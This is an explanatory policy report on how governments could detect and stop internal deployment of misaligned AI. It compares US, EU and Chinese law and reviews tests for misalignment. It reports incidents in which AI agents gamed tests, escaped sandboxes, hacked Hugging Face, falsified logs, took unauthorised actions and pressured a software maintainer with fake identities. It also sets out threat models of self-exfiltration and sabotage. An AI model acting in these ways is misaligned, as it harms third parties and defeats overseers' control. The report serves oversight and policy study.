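# Could a government stop rival laboratories and countries from deploying misaligned AI, and what would international coordination require?

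## What is internal deployment, and why would a government want to stop it?

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model inside the organisation that built it. A company can use a new model for its own programming and research well before any customer sees it, and some models are never released to customers at all. Policymakers have mostly focused on AI as a product, so internal deployment drew little attention for years. It draws more now because the leading companies, most of them American or Chinese, use their newest models to help build the next ones, and because in July 2026 models being tested inside one such company broke into the systems of another. A government that wanted to prevent the internal use of an unsafe model would face different problems with domestic companies than with foreign ones.

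### Terms

A trained AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. They fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can use the model. *Compute* is computing power, counted in arithmetic operations. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes a vast amount of compute. Several laws set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, which would take a laptop doing a trillion operations a second about three million years. *Laboratories* are the companies and state bodies that train frontier models.

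*Internal deployment* means using a model within the laboratory that developed it, as when an engineer asks an unreleased model to fix a bug in the laboratory's own code. *External deployment* means making a model available to customers or the public, for example as a chatbot on a student's phone. A *misaligned* system is one that pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend and would not accept. A coding assistant that is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead is misaligned, even if it has no malicious purpose.

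Definitions of internal deployment vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead includes any model that does privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. Under that definition, a chatbot already on sale to the public counts once its maker uses it to write training code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likewise includes released models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The broader definition fits the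 danger better, because a model can still harm its maker's systems after it goes on sale.

### Why the riskiest use may come before release

When a laboratory finishes training a model, its staff start testing and using it before anyone outside has access. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Later gaps look shorter, though laboratories seldom publish them. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It then gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, on the grounds that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws would help attackers if anyone could buy it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company's most capable system is usually one that the public cannot yet examine.

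The version in use at this stage may also be the least restrained. Laboratories train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" variants, which comply with everything. An internal failure does less damage to a company's sales and reputation than a public one, so the company has less incentive to refine the model. Safeguards also tend to reduce a model's abilities, which gives staff who want a fast tool a reason to loosen them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative, because outsiders have almost no information about the safeguards on internal models.

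A model that works for its own developer may also need more access than a chatbot that customers use through a web page. It may need to read the company's code, including the code for its security and monitoring systems, and to write new code and run it on the company's machines. At present the better practice is for a human engineer to review what the model writes before it goes into the shared code base. Stix and colleagues expect models to write more code than reviewers can check, and they note that a model with enough permissions could alter its own training or oversight, or its successor's.

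Internal use differs in kind from a risky product launch because it can affect the next model. A flaw in a released model does its damage in public, where users complain and journalists write about it, but a flaw in a model that writes the training code, generates the training data or grades the next model can pass into every model that follows. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, so the choices made there determine which public systems will exist and when. Commercial pressure may widen the gap between internal and public systems, because a laboratory with a model that speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors, and the surest way to do that is not to sell it.

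There is a decent case for allowing internal deployment. A laboratory has to run a model in order to test it, and a long internal period can be a sign of caution. OpenAI finished its speech generator Voice Engine in late 2022 and held it back until early 2024, using the time for safety research, which Stix and colleagues commend. Delaney and colleagues think the weights of an internal model are probably no easier to steal than those of a released one, and possibly harder. A ban on all internal use would also ban testing. A narrower ban would target misaligned models that have broad permissions and are doing real work.

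### How control could slip away

*Loss of control* means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct it or shut it down. Stix and colleagues start with how misalignment arises. A training environment may reward the wrong thing by mistake, or a model may behave well in training and then behave differently once its surroundings change. Some researchers add a more general hypothesis, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. On this hypothesis, a system that pursues a long and complex task may come to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whatever the task is. A system that does this covertly and strategically while appearing well behaved is *scheming*. Experimenters have seen clumsy versions of scheming in controlled settings.

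On this account, using such a system for AI research carries two risks, the first of which is speed. Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms alone currently let a laboratory reach the same performance with a third of the compute each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. They then suppose that an AI system raises the yearly gain to ninefold. After t years efficiency has grown by 9^t, and setting 9^t = 3 gives t = 1/2, so the laboratory makes a year's progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, which is slightly confusing because a ninefold gain is two ordinary years of progress in one, a doubling of speed. A true tripling would mean a 27-fold gain each year and would cut the twelve months to four. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. But even a doubling would halve the time available for testing each model before its replacement arrives,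 and the laboratory has a strong incentive to switch to the replacement at once.

Developers could also lose control gradually. Stix and colleagues imagine a system given the broad mission of improving AI research. After it cuts the cost of training by two thirds, its developers give it harder work and more freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective then get in its way. Working around them helps it complete its tasks, and because success is reinforced, evading oversight eventually becomes a stable habit. By then the system may have its own compute, hidden copies of itself, and influence over both the monitoring software and the next model. When the developers notice, they may have no practical way to revoke its access.

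According to Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), that story requires a system that does AI research inside the company, is highly capable, and is both misaligned and inclined to scheme. The danger becomes acute if the system also passes its misalignment on to later models. The companies have confirmed that they use AI extensively for research. It is unknown whether any current model would scheme in earnest, and a developer could unknowingly deploy one that does, since a successful schemer conceals the evidence.

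In work from IAPS, Delaney and colleagues sort the possible damage into three harms, a classification that depends less on that one story. Someone or something could sabotage the laboratory's research, for example by corrupting the data or the graders that shape the next model. People inside the company could use an unrestrained model to develop weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Or the weights could get out, and the developer's safeguards would no longer apply. A rogue employee could cause any of these harms, and in principle so could a rogue model. In an earlier IAPS paper, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney name the versions that a model could cause: running unauthorised copies of itself on company servers (internal rogue deployment), leaking itself to the outside (self-exfiltration), and corrupting the models that follow (successor sabotage). They also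 stress theft by foreign states, which gives governments a reason to care even if they doubt that models will ever scheme.

Governments also have a motive to stop internal deployment because people could use an AI system to seize power, even if the model is perfectly obedient. Stix and colleagues devote half of their threat analysis to this kind of misuse. For instance, a few executives with sole access to a system far ahead of anything public could use it to gather economic and political power and, at the extreme, take control of the state.

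### The breach of Hugging Face

Until 2026, most of this argument relied on hypothetical cases. In July of that year, agents running inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* here is one running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

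The trouble had started in training two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store asking for it. Other agents found such notes, and agents began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of the activity. On 27 June, after a security alert during a test, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

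Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. By 19 July the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a security alert that day started an investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its role public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the events of May and June as warning signs, and OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

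OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

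As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained the wrong way. The attack on Hugging Face was largely an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

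By the definition above, this was clearly misalignment. The agents used means that nobody at OpenAI intended, and some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. A few others dropped out for that reason. The incident is much weaker evidence of scheming. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did falsify some of their own logs in over 7% of the transcripts examined, but in small and easily spotted trials, as part of the effort to fool the scorer. The evidence that deception was rare is limited, because the inquiry covered about a week of activity and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, for much of the reading.

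OpenAI did report one finding relevant to the slower route to loss of control. During a training run that fed into the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and ways around the rules, and the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI says only that it may have contributed to what happened in July. Still, this is a crude form of the mechanism Stix and colleagues had described a year earlier, in which a workaround earns a reward and becomes a habit, though here there was no grand objective behind it.

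All these episodes arose in training or testing, not in ordinary work for staff or customers. Ordinary use may be safer because OpenAI's production safeguards were absent from these episodes. The company later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold on the same kind of test. It also calculated that the monitors it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both figures itself after the fact, and the outside inquiry did not cover safeguards. Ordinary use may also be riskier, because these agents had to break out of a sealed environment, while a model that writes code for the laboratory starts with some of the access they had to steal. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule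 that takes effect at release would not have applied to it.

Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Apollo Research surveyed the literature and found that some writers include failures already occurring in today's systems, while others reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. The incident doesn't meet the narrower definition, because OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the main model's weights.

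### What "prevent" can mean

People who ask whether a government could prevent something like this may be thinking of any of three jobs. *Knowing* means finding out that a model exists, what work it does inside the company and whether it is misaligned. OpenAI had complete access to its own logs, yet it took about eight weeks after first seeing forbidden internet use to understand what its agents were doing. A regulator would start with much less information, even where the law now requires some reporting on internal use, and no test is good enough to settle whether a model is misaligned.

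*Stopping* means that someone with authority gives an order and someone else carries it out in time, and the timing is the difficult part. The agents took three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's production servers. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and ministries don't work that fast.

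*Deterring* a laboratory means making it expect to lose more than it gains by using a model it has doubts about. This can influence decisions, but it works less well against accidents. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, but people there did decide to let a test continue in June and to restart the tests in July, and a penalty might have changed those decisions.

Each job depends on where the developer is. A government can in principle demand documents from a laboratory under its own law, send inspectors, impose fines and go to court. It has none of these powers over a laboratory in another country, but it can restrict things the laboratory needs from abroad, such as advanced chips, or bargain with the state that does have authority there. Even finding out what a foreign laboratory is doing is hard, because the kind of rapid, software-driven progress that Stix and colleagues describe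 requires few new chips or buildings, so a foreign government might see nothing to react to.

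## Which laws reach a model used only inside a company?

Several AI laws now mention internal use, but none clearly lets an official shut down a model that no customer has used. In the United States, California's law is the only one of its kind in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has stronger powers, though it is disputed whether they cover models used only inside a company. China's main rules on generative AI exempt such models. The laws can be compared by whether they cover internal use, what companies must report, who may inspect, and whether anyone can order a stop.

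### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the archived copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so it covers a company before the model is released. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

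The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report required for a new model is due only at release. Other provisions cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework, meaning its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and must cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

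The company largely decides what these duties require, because the statute sets no level of risk at which internal use has to stop. A laboratory that runs a dangerous model on its research computers violates the law only if its framework promised not to. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category and a far smaller share for the leading ones. The act gives state officials no right to enter the premises or test the model, and it provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation.

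Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the risk must be a foreseeable one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. In the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents falsified some logs, but the outside investigators saw little sign that they meant to deceive people. On a plain reading, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

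With no inspectors, the state depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees who warn the Attorney General or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for models that a laboratory builds for defense or intelligence work.

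On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, both about auditors. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risk (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, but it gives developers a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat a proper audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was acting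 because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of California's definitions and duties, and it also leaves the word "extensively" undefined. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical incidents and a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. Developers must send their internal-use summaries quarterly unless the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule.

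The act also forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but it need not include anything about the safety of any model. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

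Location may be a bigger limit, because the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That almost certainly covers a chatbot sold to the public, but it may not cover a model used only by a company's staff in San Francisco, on servers in another state. The limit is therefore most likely to exclude internal models, which outsiders know least about.

Illinois has gone further than either state on inspection. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework duty and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Every year from then, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the framework and disclosure rules, including those on internal use. The auditor can see unredacted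 versions of all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the company may require the work to be done on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The company cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result.

The Illinois audit examines conduct and paperwork more than the model. An auditor could find that a laboratory skipped its own risk review before giving an internal model access to the code base. The act doesn't require the auditor to determine whether the model is misaligned, and the state sees only a redacted report. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law relies on does not exist yet. The penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and only the state's Attorney General can enforce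 them.

### Three gaps

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules and one federal bill, and found three gaps. They trace the weaknesses to product law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before putting it on the market, and that the danger starts at that point.

California and New York require a risk review before "extensive" internal use, but neither statute defines the term, which could refer to hours of use, the number of users, or how much the company relies on the results. The research prototype behind most of the July attack was running in training and tests, not doing jobs for staff. The agents' activity looks extensive by volume, but a lawyer could argue that testing a model is not using it.

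Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. A model that helps write its successor is both doing operational work and taking part in research, and Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between the two could burden legitimate experiments. They suggest that lawmakers could look at what a system does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or set a limit on the total compute used to run it. Companies would have to report what their systems do, and regulators would struggle to check those reports. A compute limit would be easier to verify but would track the danger less closely.

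The second gap is timing, because an internal model can change every day while its assessments come at intervals. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model can do things that nobody has assessed, but if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company has no duty to disclose them. The next quarterly summary may mention the result, but without the underlying test data. At OpenAI, 62 days passed between the agents' first note and the end of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

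The third is information. A regulator usually has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it, and an internal model has no customers, reviews or press coverage to reveal it. Kwon and Casper give the example of the federal bill, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers. A company could run a powerful internal model for years without receiving such a demand because nobody in the department knew to send one. New York's register will list the companies but not their models, so it solves only half of this problem. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

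Illinois's audits, which came after the paper, should narrow the information gap. An auditor inside the company can find a model that regulators don't know about, but the state will learn of it only if the finding is included in the report and not redacted.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Union has far more enforcement power than any American state. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But it is unclear whether the Act covers a model used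 only inside a company.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model used only inside a company, because it treats models and systems differently. A system is a working product built around a model, such as a coding agent with tools and permissions. The Act covers systems that a company puts on the market or "puts into service", which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for one's own use. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. A laboratory could therefore argue that it has never marketed its internal model and has no obligations for it under the Act.

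*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum of 8 December 2025 from Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance* programme, argues that the Act covers models used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper rely on it for their own account. The argument rests on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. According to the memorandum, an internal model that does useful work nearly always has tools and connections to the company's infrastructure, which make it part of a system. Using that system in-house puts it into service, so both the system and the model come under the Act.

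Two research exemptions could also block this reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper read this as covering only work done before the system is used, so the exemption ends once the company starts relying on it. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. They think this covers systems such as models built specifically to study misalignment, but not the use of a system to speed up commercial product development.

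The best textual argument against coverage also comes from Recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and when nobody's rights are affected. A laboratory would say that its internal coding agent meets these conditions. Supporters of coverage can reply that an agent writing the training code for next year's chatbot is essential to a product. Much depends on whether "essential" means that the company could not make the product without the agent, or only that the agent contributes to it. A recital can guide a court but is not binding on its own, so both sides' arguments from it are weaker.

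Geography is another difficulty for the broad reading, because Article 3(11) refers to own use in the Union and the leading American laboratories do much of their research in California. Apollo's argument looks fairly strong for a developer that uses a model inside the EU to build products for sale, but it is much weaker for one that keeps the model on American servers for American staff. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

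Even for a model within the Act's scope, the Commission gets less information about internal use than about a release. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires incident reports throughout a model's life, even if it is never released. But the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the developer places the model on the market. Before that, regulators mostly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. This timing is in some tension with the broad reading of Recital 97, under which internal use counts as placing a model on the market and the detailed report should be due then too. Developers also decide for themselves whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

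The power to stop a model has a similar limit. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A recall has no effect on a model that was never released. The Commission might try to use its risk-reduction power instead, for example to make a laboratory remove an internal agent's access to the training code. That would be a new use of the provision, and the developer would probably contest it in court.

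### China

China's main rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it as a service to the public in mainland China.

China's rules require providers of public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Officials can inspect providers, ask about their training data, and suspend a service in serious cases. None of this applies to a model that only the developer's own engineers use, because the rules are largely meant to control what the Chinese public reads and sees.

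Beijing could still stop an internal model. Chinese authorities have broad powers under cybersecurity, data and national security law, and considerable informal influence over companies. But the exemption removes the routine reporting through which they would learn of a model they might want to stop. A Chinese laboratory's internal model is thus nearly as invisible under these rules as an American laboratory's is in a state with no AI law.

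### The federal government in Washington

The United States has an executive order, a one-page agreement and a task force, but no federal statute on the internal use of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and several other bills are before Congress, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no consensus on what a final law should contain.

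President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered". A developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that section 3(c) bars reading the order to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

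The scheme does little about internal deployment. The 30-day access period is counted back from a planned release, so a model that the company never plans to release has no access period. Even when a release is planned, the developer can use the model for its own research before the 30 days begin. The test also measures skill at hacking rather than a tendency to hack unasked. The order does put some pressure on companies to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. The same lawyers note that some critics object to the order as a step toward regulation, while others consider it too weak for the threat.

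The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to covering models used only inside a company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, including for hacking and unintended access to technical systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. An incident like the one in July falls more clearly under the first layer than under California's definition of a critical safety incident. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the Accord gives officials no power to compel anything. It says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the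 commitments into law.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its stated aim is to keep America in the lead while protecting the interests of Americans. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It was announced as a coordinating and advisory group, with no new power over laboratories.

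### The case for voluntary rules, and the reply

The administration's main reason for keeping its approach voluntary is competition with China. An earlier draft of the June order reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release. Arnold & Porter report that the White House pulled it on 21 May after Trump raised concerns that it would hinder American companies against Chinese models. The final version cut the period to 30 days. The worry about delay has some basis, since a 90-day review would have more than doubled the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement. A 30-day review would have fitted within those six weeks. Trump also sees the industry as driving the stock market, and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

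Critics answer that the companies have too much at stake to police themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren made that argument about the chipmaker Nvidia when she called for binding law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to tell why they act as they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the companies themselves are telling the government that success could end human life, and he compares continuing on those terms to Russian roulette.

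The events of July partly support each side. Self-policing worked as intended when OpenAI promptly disclosed its role and let outside investigators in, although state law may not have required even a report. But no outsider could overrule its staff when they let the June test continue. The administration's argument has a weakness on internal deployment. The competitive harm it fears comes from delaying a release, and a duty to tell the government what a model is doing inside the company need not delay anything. The argument is much stronger against rules that would make a laboratory wait for permission before using its own model.

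The table sets out the position in December 2026, with the start dates of laws that have passed but do not yet apply.

| Law or measure | Does it cover internal use? | What must be reported? | Who may inspect? | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Summaries of internal-risk assessments, normally quarterly; critical incidents within 15 days | No one | No; fines up to $1 million |
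| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026; SB 813 criteria due by 2028) | No separate duty | Nothing by developers under SB 813 | Auditors, if the developer chooses to hire them | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, if the model is at least partly in New York | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; a company disclosure statement | No one | No; fines up to $3 million |
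| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Yes, with the same undefined term | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | A private auditor, every year | No; fines up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act (Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026) | Disputed | Safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed model report on market placement | The Commission or its experts, for covered models | From the market, yes; inside the company, unclear |
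| China's generative AI measures (in force since 2023) | No, expressly exempt | Nothing for internal models | Officials, for public services only | Public services only |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Nothing; early access is voluntary | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Yes, as a voluntary promise | Reports to the company's own board | An outside auditor | No public official |

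## Could a regulator tell that a model is misaligned?

Nobody can yet measure misalignment directly, because nobody can read a model's goals from its weights. Regulators therefore have to rely on a proxy, and the law needs one that officials can check and companies can dispute in court. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the model's dangerous abilities, its behavior in tests, and the developer's written argument that the model is safe.

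### Compute and dangerous abilities

Compute is the easiest of these to count. Before a training run starts, a laboratory knows roughly how many operations it will take, and an official can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. The state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations works reasonably well for deciding which companies must report. It can't identify a misaligned model, because a version that refuses dangerous requests and a helpful-only version of the same model take almost the same compute to train. The threshold also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Stix and colleagues assume, a laboratory could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, which is below the threshold.

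Tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better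 starting position than AISI intended.

These results are informative about skill but reveal very little about alignment. A well-behaved model and a misaligned one with the same skills would get the same score, and network defenders want those skills too. A model that fails might still succeed with better tools or a bigger budget, so a failure isn't reassuring either. Misalignment can also distort the measurement itself. When METR (2026) estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's cheating.

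### Behavior in tests

A regulator could instead judge a model by what it does when it has a chance to misbehave. But every model that AISI checked for cheating on its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and models often failed to admit it afterwards. A rule against any misbehavior would ban all of these models, so a regulator has to decide how frequent and how serious misbehavior must be to justify a ban.

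AISI got its most detailed evidence by accident. In July 2026, it ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and that AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When challenged, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

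Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Samples this small can also miss a problem entirely. A model that misbehaves once in 35 runs on average has about a 36% chance of completing 35 independent runs without an incident.

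People could also disagree about how far the models were to blame. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they could solve the task only by going outside its scope. OpenAI notes in its own account that nobody had told them how they could use the internet, and AISI has not established whether they understood that their targets were real. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly. A company facing a halt on evidence like this would surely argue that the test was at fault.

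The behavior began on 25 July, but AISI's own specialists did not catch it until 28 July, when the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. A regulator who reads a company's quarterly summary would see much less of the evidence than AISI did.

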